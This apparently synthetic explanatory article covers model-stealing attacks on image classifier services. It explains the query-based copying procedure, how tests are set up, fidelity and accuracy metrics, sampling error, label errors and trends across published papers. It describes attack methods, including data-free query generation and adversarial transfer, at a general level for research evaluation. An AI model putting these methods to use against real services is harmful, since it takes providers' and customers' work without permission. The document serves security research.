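# How imitation attacks on image classification services are tested, and what the tests show

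## What an imitation attack is and how a test of one is set up

An image classifier is a computer model that assigns a picture to one class from a fixed list, such as species of birds or types of traffic sign. Companies sell access to such models over the internet. A customer sends an image and gets an answer back, while the model stays on the provider's machines. In an imitation attack, someone with no more access than a customer uses those answers to train a second classifier that behaves like the first. The classifier under attack is called the victim model, or victim, and the attacker's classifier is called the copy.

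The attack has five steps:

1. The attacker collects images, which need no labels. These are the query set.
2. The attacker sends the images to the victim. One image and the answer that comes back make one query.
3. The attacker stores each answer beside its image. The pairs form a training set in which the victim has done the work of a human annotator.
4. The attacker trains the copy on the pairs.
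5. The attacker, or a researcher playing that part, tests the copy on fresh images.

*Knockoff Nets* (Orekondy, Schiele and Fritz, 2019) describes the attacker's access as "image in, predictions out". The training in step 4 is ordinary, except that the targets come from the victim instead of from human labels. For each image, the training program compares the copy's output with the target and adjusts the copy's weights (the internal numbers that determine its behaviour) to shrink the difference. The difference is usually measured by the cross-entropy, −Σ t_k log p_k, where p_k is the probability the copy gives to class k, t_k is the target for that class, and the sum runs over all classes.

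Knowledge distillation similarly trains a small "student" model on the outputs of a large "teacher", but the person doing it normally has the teacher and its training data. An imitation attacker has only the interface, so Orekondy and colleagues treat distillation as the special case in which the attacker already knows the victim's model, task and data.

### Names and origin

Researchers have no standard terms for these attacks or the models involved. In *I Know What You Trained Last Summer*, a survey of more than 100 papers on attacks and defences, Oliynyk, Mayer and Rauber (2023) found "copy attack", "mimicking attack" and "duplication attack" as well as the more common "model stealing" and "model extraction". Researchers also call the victim the target, oracle or mentor, and the copy the substitute, surrogate, clone or knockoff. Below, "imitation attack", "model stealing" and "model extraction"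 all mean the five steps above. Other writers sometimes also use "stealing" and "extraction" for attempts to recover a model's exact weights or training settings. *Efficient Defense Against Model Stealing Attacks on Convolutional Neural Networks* (2023) also includes attacks that exploit access to the hardware, which it groups separately from those that use only the query interface.

Current research on imitation attacks goes back to *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues, 2016). An API is an interface through which one program sends requests to another. Lowd and Meek had earlier shown how to recover a linear classifier from the labels it returns. *Stealing Machine Learning Models* extended the idea to several model types and to the commercial services of Amazon and BigML. Its most efficient attacks calculated a model's weights directly instead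 of imitating its behaviour. A logistic regression, a simple two-class model, has one weight for each of its d input features plus a constant β. If the service reports a probability p for input x, then log(p/(1−p)) = w·x + β, which is linear in the unknowns w and β. An attacker can therefore solve for all of them with d+1 suitable queries. This took 41 queries on average across the study's two-class datasets.

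Equation-solving takes more queries as models grow. A small neural network with 2,225 unknowns took 11,125 queries before the extracted model agreed with the original on 99.96% of test inputs, and ResNet-34, a common image classifier, has about 21 million weights. For services that return only a class name, Tramèr and colleagues proposed a cruder method called the retraining approach, in which the attacker queries the model, collects the answers and fits a new model to them locally. Attacks on image classifiers developed from this approach. When Orekondy and colleagues tried the 2016 method on much larger vision models, the copies did no better than chance. Their own attack instead trained a large network on the target model's answers to ordinary photographs.

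Attackers also differ in what they want a copy for. *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* (Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues, 2019) separates theft, where the attacker wants a working classifier without paying to develop it, from reconnaissance, where the attacker uses the copy to carry out a further attack. *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (2016) describes an early case of reconnaissance against image classifiers, in which the attacker sees only labels and wants to alter images so that the victim misclassifies them. Researchers therefore score a copy by how often it is right, how often it agrees with the victim, or how often images made to fool it also fool the victim.

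### The conditions a test has to fix

A copy's accuracy, the share of test images it classifies correctly, depends heavily on what the researchers allow the attacker. Two experiments on CIFAR-10, a public set of 60,000 small pictures of animals and vehicles in ten classes, produced about equally accurate copies under very different conditions. In *Extraction of Complex DNN Models*, Atli, Szyller and colleagues (2019) sent 100,000 photographs from another collection to a victim with 94.6% accuracy and obtained a copy with 88.2%. Jagielski and colleagues obtained a copy with 88.0% from 250 queries to a victim with 95.75%. They had given their attacker the victim's own 50,000 training images, without labels, and a training method called MixMatch that also learns from images the attacker never sends to the victim. Ordinary training on 250 answers gave only 53.4%.

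One condition is the form of the answer. A hard label gives only the top class, while confidence scores give a probability for each class or for several. Jagielski and colleagues distinguish five levels: the label alone, the label with its score, the scores of the k most likely classes, the scores of all classes, and the raw values (logits) from which the model computes its probabilities. The form of the answer determines what enters the cross-entropy formula. With a hard label, t_k is 1 for one class and 0 for the rest, so the sum has only one term. If the victim instead returns 0.55 for "truck" and 0.40 for "car", both numbers enter the sum, and the copy also learns how close the victim was to answering "car". Oliynyk, Mayer and Rauber (2025), in *Attackers Can Do Better*, surveyed 44 papers and report that every one that compared hard labels with probabilities got better copies from probabilities.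 A few experiments also assume that the service returns an explanation, such as a map of the image regions that most influenced the decision.

The attacker's images come in four kinds, which Oliynyk, Mayer and colleagues (2025), in *I Stolenly Swear That I Am Up to (No) Good*, a review of 47 papers on attacks against image classifiers, define by their distance from the victim's training data:

- Original data come from the same distribution as the victim's training images. In practice this often means another part of the same dataset, or even the training images themselves.
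- Problem-domain data show the same subject matter but come from a different source. An attacker who knows that the victim sorts dog breeds can collect dog photographs.
- Unrelated data, "non-problem-domain" in the review, fit neither the subject nor the distribution, as when general photographs go to a classifier of retina scans.
- Generated data contain no real photographs. Attacks that train the copy only on such images are called data-free, even where the image generator itself learned from real pictures.

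These categories overlap, and papers define them differently. Even "unrelated" images can have much in common with the victim's task. Atli and colleagues took their queries from ImageNet, a collection of 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 classes, and 42% of the class names in one victim's dataset also appear in ImageNet.

Researchers must also decide what the attacker knows about the victim's architecture, meaning the number, type and arrangement of its layers. An attacker who knows the architecture can use the same one for the copy. Researchers also choose whether the copy starts from random weights or from a pre-trained model, whose weights have already learned from another dataset, usually ImageNet. A pre-trained copy has some ability to recognise images before the victim answers any queries, so a good score afterwards does not come from the victim alone. Oliynyk and colleagues argue in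 their review that pre-trained models should be counted among the attacker's assumed resources, and they note that papers often omit whether the copy had one.

The last part of the setup is the query budget, the largest number of queries the attacker may make. It is a proxy for the attack's monetary cost and risk of discovery. Tramèr and colleagues gave Google's minimum price in 2016 as $0.50 per 1,000 queries, so 100,000 queries would have cost at least $50. Published budgets range from under 10,000 queries to over a million, with data-free attacks commonly at the upper end. The budget can overstate how many queries an attack needs. If a copy stops improving after 20,000 queries, a budget of 100,000 makes the attack appear to need five times as many as it does. How the attacker uses the budget also matters. Some attackers send the whole query set at once, while others train a provisional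 copy and use it to choose the next images, such as those it classifies with the least confidence.

### Two kinds of commercial service

Providers of machine learning over the internet sell two products that are easy to confuse in reports of attacks. One is a ready-made classifier. The provider chooses the classes, gathers the training images and trains the model, and every customer queries the same model. The other is a platform on which customers train their own classifiers. A customer uploads labelled examples, the provider's software fits a model to them, and the customer then queries that model. *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a training interface for custom models and a prediction interface for both custom and pre-trained models.

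Who loses from an attack depends on the type of service. Copying a ready-made classifier takes the provider's own work. On a platform, the loss may fall on the customer who supplied the data, particularly if the customer can charge other people for queries to the model, as Google and BigML allowed in 2016. The provider may also lose if it recovers the cost of training through later query fees.

For a researcher, the larger difference is in what can be measured. Someone who uploads a public dataset to a platform knows the classes, the training examples and the correct labels of the test examples. Only the provider's choice of model and settings is unknown. With a ready-made classifier, the researcher usually knows none of this. Tramèr and colleagues attacked the Amazon and BigML platforms, using only models that they had trained in their own accounts. They showed that the interfaces leaked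 enough to reconstruct simple models, but they did not copy an image classifier that Amazon had built and was selling.

### The standard laboratory test

Researchers usually run the experiment without involving a company, using a public dataset in place of a company's private one. The dataset comes divided into training and test images, and the researchers train a victim on the training images. They then hide the victim behind a query function, a piece of code that accepts an image and returns only the agreed form of answer. The attacking program may call this function up to the budget but may not read the victim's weights. Once the program has trained a copy, the researchers run the victim and the copy on the test images and compare the results. Scoring is simple because the dataset's labels are known.

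In one such test, Atli and colleagues built five victims, each by training a pre-trained ResNet-34 further on one dataset. They queried all five with the same 100,000 ImageNet photographs, 100 from each ImageNet class. For each photograph, a victim returned a probability for each of its own classes. They made the copies by training other pre-trained ResNet-34 models on the victims' answers for 100 passes through the data.

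| Victim's dataset | Classes | Training images | Test images | Victim's accuracy | Copy's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caltech (varied objects) | 256 | 23,703 | 6,904 | 74.6% | 72.2% |
| CUBS (bird species) | 200 | 5,994 | 5,794 | 77.2% | 70.9% |
| Diabetic5 (retina scans) | 5 | 85,108 | 21,278 | 71.1% | 53.5% |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 43 | 39,209 | 12,630 | 98.1% | 94.8% |
| CIFAR-10 (animals, vehicles) | 10 | 50,000 | 10,000 | 94.6% | 88.2% |

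Four of the five copies come within about seven percentage points of their victims, although the attacker never used an image from the victim's dataset. However, the setup favored the attacker, because the copy had the same architecture as the victim even though the attacker was assumed not to know it. Atli and colleagues did this to reproduce the original *Knockoff Nets* experiments. When they later gave the copy a different architecture, or had the victim return only a hard label, the attack became less effective.

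A report of a test also needs to give the victim's accuracy, because naming the dataset is not enough to identify the victim. In the original experiments on retina scans, the victim had 58.1% accuracy and the copy 47.7%, or 82% of the victim's figure. In the reproduction, the victim was much more accurate, and the copy reached only 75% of its accuracy. Atli and colleagues attribute the difference to the two victims having labelled the query images differently.

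Other researchers use the same setup under different conditions. For *Attackers Can Do Better*, Oliynyk and colleagues trained three victims on CIFAR-10, with accuracies from 91.76% to 97.14%, and let them return only hard labels. They ran 180 attack configurations against each victim, using original, problem-domain and generated images and query limits of 1,000, 5,000, 10,000, 20,000 and 45,000, and scored every copy on the same 10,000 test images. *Model Stealing Through the Lens of Model Multiplicity* (2026) also uses this setup, and divides each dataset into 60% for training the victim, 20% for the attacker and 20% for testing. This gives the attacker images from the victim's own distribution, which an outsider would seldom have when a company's dataset is private.

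## How the copy's score is compared with the victim's

A test produces three lists for the same images: the dataset's labels, the victim's answers and the copy's answers. The copy's accuracy is the share of its answers that match the labels, and its fidelity is the share that match the victim's answers. The two scores can differ because the copy may be right where the victim is wrong, and may make mistakes the victim doesn't.

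### The scores

Let N be the number of test images, x_i the i-th image and y_i its label. The victim assigns x_i the class f(x_i), and the copy assigns it the class g(x_i). #{...} is the number of images for which the statement in braces is true.

- The copy's accuracy is a = #{g(x_i) = y_i} / N. The victim's accuracy, v, has f in place of g.
- Relative accuracy is a / v.
- Fidelity is F = #{g(x_i) = f(x_i)} / N. The labels play no part in it.
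- Joint accuracy is J = #{g(x_i) = f(x_i) = y_i} / N, the share of images that both models classify correctly.
- Transferability is T = #{f(x_i′) ≠ f(x_i)} / M. Here x_i′ is an adversarial image, a slightly altered version of x_i to which the copy gives a different class, and M is the number of such images.

Oliynyk and colleagues introduced joint accuracy in *Attackers Can Do Better*, and one of their attacks on CIFAR-10 shows how the scores fit together. The victim was a ResNet-34 trained from random weights, with 93.61% accuracy. The copy was a pre-trained ResNet-34 that learned from the victim's hard labels for 45,000 original images. It reached 96.67% accuracy, 93.50% fidelity and 92.15% joint accuracy. Together with the victim's accuracy, these numbers divide the 10,000 test images into five groups:

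| Result on the image | How to calculate the share | Images |
|---|---|---|
| Both models right | J | 9,215 |
| Victim right, copy wrong | v − J | 146 |
| Copy right, victim wrong | a − J | 452 |
| Both wrong, same class | F − J | 135 |
| Both wrong, different classes | the remainder | 52 |

The copy's relative accuracy is 96.67/93.61, or 1.03, so it classifies better than the victim. Its pre-training on ImageNet, which the victim lacked, probably accounts for part of the lead. But the copy repeats only 135 of the victim's 639 mistakes, or 21%. It therefore gives an attacker a working classifier but much less information about where the victim goes wrong, a difference that relative accuracy alone would not reveal.

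Oliynyk and colleagues reviewed attacks on image classifiers and found that papers report accuracy more often than any other score. They recommend reporting fidelity as well.

On datasets with many classes, researchers sometimes report top-5 accuracy, which counts an answer as right if the correct label is among the model's five most likely classes. The ImageNet victim that Jagielski and colleagues attacked had 84.2% ordinary (top-1) accuracy and 97.2% top-5 accuracy.

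Another variant gives every class equal weight, however rare it is. *PRADA* (Juuti, Szyller and colleagues, 2018) used this measure, a macro-averaged F-score, because some traffic signs in GTSRB are much rarer than others. The score treats the victim's answers as the truth. For each class, it combines precision P (the share of images the copy assigns to the class that the victim also assigns to it) with recall R (the share of images the victim assigns to the class that the copy also assigns to it) as 2PR/(P + R), then averages the results across classes. Suppose a victim assigns 95% of the test images to one class and 5% to another. A copy that always names the common class has 95% fidelity, but its F-scores for the two classes are 0.97 and 0, which average to 0.49.

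### Transferability

Measuring transferability requires more decisions than the other scores because the researcher must first make the adversarial images. The simplest common method, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), brightens or darkens each pixel by the same small amount, choosing the direction that would increase the copy's error. Iterative versions take several smaller steps and recalculate the directions each time. The researcher also sets a maximum change per pixel. Larger changes fool more models, but people notice them more easily.

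Tests can also differ in what counts as success. In a non-targeted test, any change in the victim's answer counts. In a targeted test, the attacker picks a wrong class in advance, and the victim has to give that class. Juuti and colleagues tried several methods on copies of classifiers for MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, allowing each pixel to change by up to 64 of its 255 brightness steps. With FGSM, 24.4% of the adversarial images changed the victim's answer, and with an iterative version 57.4% did. The targeted figures were 8.3% and 12.2%. Random changes of the same maximum size, made without a copy, changed the victim's answer in 7.5% of cases, so the natural baseline for transferability is not zero.

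Published transferability scores are hard to compare because papers use different methods and allow different maximum changes to the images. Even within one study, a copy with a higher agreement score can have lower transferability. Juuti and colleagues ran two attacks on a GTSRB victim with the same number of queries. One produced a copy with an agreement score of 62.5% and a targeted transferability of 27.5%, while the other produced a copy with scores of 47.6% and 84.8%.

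### Three goals for an attack

Jagielski and colleagues define three goals for an attacker, from easiest to hardest.

In task accuracy extraction, the attacker wants a copy that is right as often as possible on the victim's task. Formally, the attacker maximises the probability that g(x) = y, where g is the copy and the image x and its label y are drawn from the task's distribution. Accuracy on a test set estimates that probability. This is the easiest goal because the copy does not have to reproduce the victim's mistakes.

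In fidelity extraction, the attacker wants a copy whose output resembles the victim's on images from some chosen distribution. Jagielski and colleagues count two outputs as similar if the top class is the same, which gives the fidelity score defined above. The distribution depends on what the attacker plans to do with the copy. If the goal is to match the victim on ordinary customers' photographs, the distribution should consist of such photographs. An attacker preparing adversarial images needs the copy to behave like the victim on altered images, which transferability measures more directly than fidelity does.

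Functional equivalence requires the copy to give the same output as the victim for every possible input, including meaningless ones. The whole output must match, not just the top class. Jagielski and colleagues set aside the even stricter aim of recovering the victim's exact weights, because different weights can produce identical outputs. In the kind of network they study, multiplying a neuron's incoming weights and bias by a positive number and dividing its outgoing weights by the same number leaves the network's behaviour unchanged.

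A single disagreement on a test set proves that the copy and the victim are not functionally equivalent, but agreement on every image in a finite test set cannot prove that they are. A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers with 256 possible values each, so there are about 10^7398 possible inputs. If the copy and the victim agreed on all 10,000 test images, a researcher could conclude with 95% confidence that they disagree on less than about 0.03% of images from the same source, but could not apply that limit to other inputs. In general, the limit is about 3/N for N test images with no disagreements.

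The researcher also cannot assume that any remaining differences would be easy to find. Jagielski and colleagues construct small networks whose output is zero except on a tiny part of the input space. With 30 neurons and 256 values per pixel, that part can be as small as one input in 10^24, and two such networks could differ only there. The same paper proves that deciding whether two networks are equivalent is NP-hard even when both sets of weights are known, which means that no known method can do it quickly in every case.

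Evidence that the two models are equivalent must therefore come from how the attacker built the copy. Jagielski and colleagues solved for the weights of networks with a single hidden layer, using the victim's raw outputs at 64-bit precision. Their method differs greatly from training a ResNet on an image service's answers.

Experiments also show that a copy can agree closely with the victim on one kind of input but not on another. Juuti and colleagues tested attacks on MNIST and measured agreement on both real digits and images of random pixels. An attack from a 2016 paper by Tramèr and colleagues had the best agreement of any method they compared on random pixels, but its agreement score on real digits was 6.3%. Jagielski and colleagues found the opposite pattern in an experiment on small pictures of clothing, with about 93% fidelity on test images and about 60% on random pixels.

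### The limits that accuracy places on fidelity

Many papers report only the two accuracies, v and a. These limit the possible values of fidelity, and they almost determine it if the victim is very accurate.

The upper limit on F is 1 − |v − a|, because the two models' answers must differ on every image that exactly one of them classifies correctly. The share of such images is (v − J) + (a − J) = v + a − 2J. Joint accuracy J cannot exceed the smaller of v and a, so this share is at least |v − a|.

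The models agree wherever both are right, so J is a lower limit for F. The victim is wrong on a share 1 − v of the images and the copy on a share 1 − a. Together, their mistakes cover (1 − v) + (1 − a) of the test set if they never fall on the same image, and less if they overlap. Both models are right on the rest, so J, and therefore F, is at least 1 − (1 − v) − (1 − a) = v + a − 1. If that number is negative, the limit is zero.

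Research on other subjects uses the same reasoning. *The Illusion of Equivalency* (2026), a paper on language models, proves that joint accuracy is at least the larger of v + a − 1 and zero, and at most the smaller of v and a. *Beyond accuracy* (2020), which compares image networks with human observers, derives the upper limit 1 − |v − a| for a slightly different kind of agreement. That measure counts two wrong answers as agreement even if they name different classes, so its lower limit is |v + a − 1|, which differs from the limit for fidelity only if the accuracies add up to less than 100%.

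*Stealix* (Zhuang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports 98.2% accuracy for a victim and 65.9% for its copy on a ten-class satellite-image test. It does not report fidelity, but the two accuracies limit it to a 3.6-point range, from 64.1% (98.2 + 65.9 − 100) to 67.7% (100 − (98.2 − 65.9)). For a victim and copy that are each 80% accurate, fidelity can be anywhere from 60%, where the copy is right on every image the victim gets wrong, to 100%, where it repeats every one of the victim's mistakes.

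As long as v + a is at least 1, the distance between the limits is 2(1 − max(v, a)), or twice the error rate of the more accurate model. That is 2 × 1.8 = 3.6 points in the satellite example and 2 × 20 = 40 points for the two models at 80%. Fidelity therefore adds the most information beyond accuracy when both models make many mistakes. When the victim is nearly perfect, fidelity almost equals the copy's accuracy.

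Even where the limits are wide, a high fidelity may show only that both models are usually right. If two models with 80% accuracy made mistakes independently, both would be right on 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of the images and both wrong on 4%, so fidelity would be between 64% and 68%. A fidelity much above 68% means the models share mistakes, but this can happen without copying, because independently trained models also tend to fail on the same difficult images.

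*Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (2025) discusses a score that allows for this, called error consistency. It compares the share of images on which both models are right or both are wrong, c_obs, with the share expected if their mistakes were independent, c_exp = va + (1 − v)(1 − a). The score is κ = (c_obs − c_exp)/(1 − c_exp). It is 1 if the models are right and wrong on exactly the same images, and 0 if they agree in this way only as often as expected by chance.

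Three attacks by Oliynyk and colleagues show what the adjustment can change. In each, the copy had the same architecture as the victim and was trained on the victim's answers to 45,000 CIFAR-10 images. The limits and κ in the table are calculated from the accuracies and joint accuracies that Oliynyk and colleagues report.

| Victim | Victim's accuracy | Copy's accuracy | Limits on fidelity | Fidelity | Victim's mistakes repeated | κ |
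|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleNet | 91.76% | 90.27% | 82.0–98.5% | 90.61% | 43.6% | 0.51 |
| ResNet-34, from random weights | 93.61% | 96.67% | 90.3–96.9% | 93.50% | 21.1% | 0.36 |
| ResNet-34, pre-trained | 97.14% | 96.49% | 93.6–99.4% | 96.84% | 51.4% | 0.53 |

The copy of SimpleNet has the lowest fidelity of the three, but it repeats twice as large a share of its victim's mistakes as the copy of the ResNet-34 trained from random weights, and its κ is higher too. Its fidelity is low mainly because its victim makes more mistakes, and a copy is less likely to match its victim's mistakes than its correct answers.

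Oliynyk and colleagues conclude from these results that the victim's accuracy limits the fidelity an attacker can reach. This is well supported as a tendency, and the arithmetic helps to explain it, since the lower limit on fidelity rises with v. But fidelity can slightly exceed the victim's accuracy. When they used a ResNet-34 to copy SimpleNet, which had an accuracy of 91.76%, fidelity reached 91.95%.

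Error consistency (κ) is undefined if both models are perfect, because there are no mistakes to compare, and it cannot be high if their accuracies are far apart. In the satellite example, κ could not exceed 0.07 even if the copy made every mistake the victim made. A weak copy of a strong victim will therefore always have a low κ, which gives no information about the attack.

### Relative accuracy and the number of classes

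Relative accuracy depends on the number of classes, so it can mislead when used to compare attacks on different victims. In the ten-class satellite test, Zhuang and colleagues report a ratio of 65.9/98.2 = 0.67. In a two-class test from the same paper, the victim had 92.0% accuracy and the copy 73.0%, which gives 0.79. By this measure, the two-class attack appears to have been more successful.

However, a copy that guessed at random would be right about half the time with two classes and about a tenth of the time with ten. Its relative accuracy would be 50/92.0 = 0.54 in the two-class test and 10/98.2 = 0.10 in the ten-class test, even though it had learned nothing in either.

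One remedy is to subtract the accuracy of guessing, c, from the copy's accuracy, a, and the victim's, v, before dividing, which gives (a − c)/(v − c), with c = 1/K for K classes. The ten-class result becomes (65.9 − 10)/(98.2 − 10) = 0.63 and the two-class result becomes (73.0 − 50)/(92.0 − 50) = 0.55, so the ten-class result is now the higher of the two.

The correction assumes that a model classifies a share s of the images correctly without guessing, and guesses on the rest with probability c of being right. Its accuracy is then s + (1 − s)c, so s = (accuracy − c)/(1 − c). Dividing the copy's s by the victim's gives the corrected ratio. Real classifiers don't fit this assumption. For example, a model that has narrowed ten classes down to two similar ones will guess right half the time, not a tenth of the time. If one class is much more common than the others, its share of the images is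 a better value for c, because always naming that class beats random guessing. Even with a correction of this kind, a hard task is not equivalent to an easy one.

Relative accuracy can also understate a large difference in errors. In the traffic-sign test by Atli and colleagues, the ratio is 0.97, yet the copy was wrong on 5.2% of the images and the victim on only 1.9%. In the satellite example, the ratio is 0.67, but the copy makes about 19 times as many mistakes as the victim. The two error rates are more useful than the ratio for deciding whether a copy could replace the original service.

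### Sampling error and repeated runs

A test set is a sample of the images a classifier might receive, so a different sample could give a different score. If the N test images are independent and the classifier's true accuracy is p, the standard error of the measured accuracy is √(p(1 − p)/N). For about 95% of samples, the measured accuracy is within 1.96 standard errors of p.

The two-class test above had only 200 images. At 73.0% accuracy, the standard error is √(0.73 × 0.27/200), or 3.1 points, so the margin of error is about ±6 points. In the same paper, a copy reached 49.6% on the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10, where the standard error is 0.5 points and the margin is about ±1 point. Halving the margin takes four times as many images.

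If the two-class copy's true accuracy were anywhere from 66.9% to 79.1%, its corrected ratio would be between 0.40 and 0.69, even if the victim's accuracy were known exactly. The satellite copy's ratio of 0.63 falls inside that range, so although the correction removes the two-class attack's apparent advantage, 200 images are too few to show that the satellite attack was better.

The same formula works for fidelity and joint accuracy, with F or J in place of p. For the gap between victim and copy, the researcher can calculate a slightly tighter margin of error, because both models classify the same images and only the images that exactly one of them gets right contribute to the gap. With u = v − J and w = a − J, the standard error of the gap is √((u + w − (u − w)²)/N). In the CIFAR-10 example, only the victim is right on 146 images and only the copy is right on 452, so the copy leads by 3.06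 points with a margin of about ±0.5. Combining the two models' errors as if they came from separate samples would have given ±0.6. This calculation needs J, which is another reason to report it.

The formula is too optimistic if the test images are not independent. Juuti and colleagues point out that GTSRB contains series of up to 30 successive photographs of the same physical sign. A model that fails on one photograph in a series will probably fail on others, so a test set with such series contains less information than the same number of independent images.

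Sampling error applies to the score of one finished copy. Repeating the attack produces a different copy, because training starts from random weights and takes the images in random order. The arithmetic on graphics processors can also vary slightly between runs. Drawing a different query set or retraining the victim adds further variation.

These differences add to the sampling error, and a larger test set does not reduce them. Suppose that repeated copies differ with a standard deviation of 2 points and that the sampling error is 0.5 points. The combined standard error for one copy is √(2² + 0.5²), or about 2.1 points, which gives a margin of about ±4 points. The ±1 calculated from 10,000 images would understate the uncertainty.

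Transferability can vary much more than that. In the MNIST experiments of Juuti and colleagues, the iterative method averaged 57.4% with a standard deviation of 7.1 points, and another iterative method averaged 40.6% with a standard deviation of 8.4 points. A single run of each could have put the two methods in the wrong order.

Zhuang and colleagues repeated each experiment three times and reported the mean. Three runs are better than one, but they give only a rough idea of the spread. The usual 95% margin for a mean of three is about 2.5 times the standard deviation of the results, compared with about 0.7 times for a mean of ten. Averaging also doesn't remove the error that comes from the choice of test images, because all three copies are tested on the same 200 images, which may happen to be easy.

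### Wrong labels in the test set

Accuracy also depends on whether the dataset's labels are correct. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) looked for errors in ten widely used test sets. An algorithm flagged suspicious labels, and people then checked them. In ImageNet's validation set, which researchers commonly use as a test set, they confirmed 2,916 errors, about 6% of the 50,000 images. The average error rate across the ten datasets was at least 3.3%. These figures are minimums because nobody checked the labels that the algorithm didn't flag. The study also found wrong labels in CIFAR-10's test set.

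Later work on ImageNet found similar numbers using different definitions. Annotators for *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers* (2026) relabelled the images of 625 classes and found that about 5% showed nothing from any ImageNet class. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) reports that raters in an earlier relabelling project, ReaL, accepted none of the classes proposed to them for 6% of the validation images. The share was 39% among the ImageNet pictures in ImageNet-Hard, a collection of difficult test images. The images on which models are repeatedly marked wrong often have wrong labels. *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (2026) shows that ImageNet's annotation errors carry over into test sets derived from it, so switching to one of those does not avoid the problem.

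If 5.8% of the test labels are wrong, a perfect classifier would score 94.2%, because its correct answers on those images would be counted as mistakes. Relative accuracy may hardly change, since the ratio stays the same if the errors remove the same proportion of correct answers from victim and copy. *Pervasive Label Errors* found in its case studies of ImageNet and CIFAR-10 that correcting the labels did not change the ranking of the models. But the proportions can differ if the victim's training data contain the same kind of labelling error as the test set. The victim may then have learned to give the wrong answers that are marked as correct, while a copy that learned from other images may not have.

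Wrong test labels do not affect fidelity, which is calculated without labels. They do affect joint accuracy, so they distort any count of repeated mistakes. Two perfect classifiers, trained separately and tested on the ImageNet validation set, would agree on every image. Both would also appear to make the same mistake on each of the 2,916 images with confirmed label errors. A researcher who calculated F − J would wrongly conclude that one model had reproduced every mistake of the other. Some of the 135 shared mistakes in the CIFAR-10 example may likewise be images that both models classified correctly.

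Fidelity can also mislead when an image shows several things. In *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers*, about 40% of the relabelled images had more than one correct ImageNet class. If a photograph shows a desk with a keyboard on it, the victim may answer "desk" and the copy "keyboard". Both are right, but the pair is scored as a disagreement when measuring fidelity, and only the answer that matches the original label is scored as correct when measuring accuracy.

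## What reviews of the published experiments find: CIFAR-10 dominates and few results are comparable

Researchers have tested most published attacks on small images from a few public datasets, and test conditions differ so much between papers that readers can rarely rank the results. The fullest account of these experiments is the 2025 review by Oliynyk and colleagues. They gathered 97 papers on attacks that copy a model's behaviour and analysed the largest group, the 47 that target image classifiers. They left out attacks that exploit physical or software traces, such as power consumption or timing, and papers that measure only transferability.

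For each paper, Oliynyk and colleagues recorded the kind of images the attacker sent, the form of the victim model's outputs, whether the attacker's model had the same architecture as the victim's, the query budget and the scores. They inferred most of this information from the experiments themselves, because few of the papers state all of the attacker's conditions and some describe conditions that none of their experiments test. They left pre-training out of the main comparison because so many papers don't mention it.

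### The datasets

The 47 papers trained victims on more than 20 datasets, but six of these account for about four fifths of the victims.

| Dataset | Pictures | Size in pixels | Classes | Training images | Test images | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Animals and vehicles, colour | 32 × 32 | 10 | 50,000 | 10,000 | 38 |
| MNIST | Handwritten digits, grey | 28 × 28 | 10 | 60,000 | 10,000 | 21 |
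| Fashion-MNIST | Clothing, grey | 28 × 28 | 10 | 60,000 | 10,000 | 18 |
| SVHN | House numbers from Google Street View, colour | 32 × 32 | 10 | 73,257 | 26,032 | 15 |
| GTSRB | German traffic signs, colour | 15 × 15 to 250 × 250 | 43 | 39,209 | 12,630 | 13 |
| CIFAR-100 | Animals, plants and objects, colour | 32 × 32 | 100 | 50,000 | 10,000 | 8 |

All but two of the papers used CIFAR-10, MNIST or Fashion-MNIST. Most used two datasets (16 papers) or four (15), but using several datasets doesn't always add much variety. *ES Attack* (Yuan, Ding and colleagues, 2020) tested an attack on MNIST, SVHN, CIFAR-10 and KMNIST, which has the same format as MNIST but shows Japanese characters. Three of the four consist of digits or characters, and none has more than ten classes.

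These datasets are probably popular largely because they are convenient. They are free and already divided into training and test images, and their small images let experiments run with less computation. A 224 × 224 pixel colour image, a common input size for ImageNet models, contains 49 times as many numbers as a CIFAR-10 image. The difference matters to researchers who train hundreds of copies, as Oliynyk and colleagues did for *Attackers Can Do Better*.

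Popular datasets also stay popular because a researcher who wants to show that a new attack improves on an old one has to use the same dataset. Oliynyk and colleagues recommend this for comparability, but they also ask researchers to study harder datasets.

### What small images hide

Attacks generally produce better copies of MNIST classifiers than of classifiers for GTSRB, SVHN or CIFAR-10, and some work only on MNIST. The review cites an attack by Milli and colleagues that sends the victim random noise. It copied MNIST classifiers but was ineffective against CIFAR-10 classifiers.

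Results can vary widely even on simple greyscale images. The 2023 survey by Oliynyk and colleagues lists another noise attack, by Roberts and colleagues, whose copies ranged from 10.47% to 95.93% accuracy. All the victim models had ten classes, so the worst copy was about as accurate as random guessing. A paper that reported only the best result would be very misleading about the attack.

The victim models also cover a narrow range of architectures. ResNet-34 is a victim in 20 papers, and AlexNet, LeNet and ResNet-18 in nine each. All four designs date from 2015 or earlier. None of the 47 papers tested an attack on an EfficientNet, a BiT model or a vision transformer, which were the leading architectures on CIFAR-10 when Oliynyk and colleagues wrote their review.

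They suggest that attacks may not carry over to such models, and cite an experiment in which Gudibande and colleagues trained open language models on ChatGPT's answers. The copies learned ChatGPT's style but were much less reliable about facts. This is weak evidence about image classifiers, because a classifier only has to choose from a fixed list of classes. A more accurate victim could be easier to copy in one respect, since it gives the attacker fewer wrong labels.

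The number of queries may be a larger obstacle. Oliynyk and colleagues divided each attack's number of queries by the number of images in the victim's training set. Most attacks used between 0.01 and 1 query per training image, but data-free attacks with budgets in the millions used at least 100 per image. One such attack in the 2023 survey, by Truong and colleagues, used 20 million queries, which is 400 per training image for a CIFAR-10 victim.

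*ES Attack* shows why generated images can take so many queries. The attacker first sends the victim images of random noise and trains a copy on the answers. In each later round, the attacker chooses target probabilities for a new set of images, adjusts each image until the copy's output is close to its target, sends the images to the victim and trains the copy on the new answers. The total number of queries is the number of images per round multiplied by the number of rounds. The early rounds are inefficient because the copy that guides the images has learned little. Yuan and colleagues found that the attack failed without this guidance, when they used only randomly generated images.

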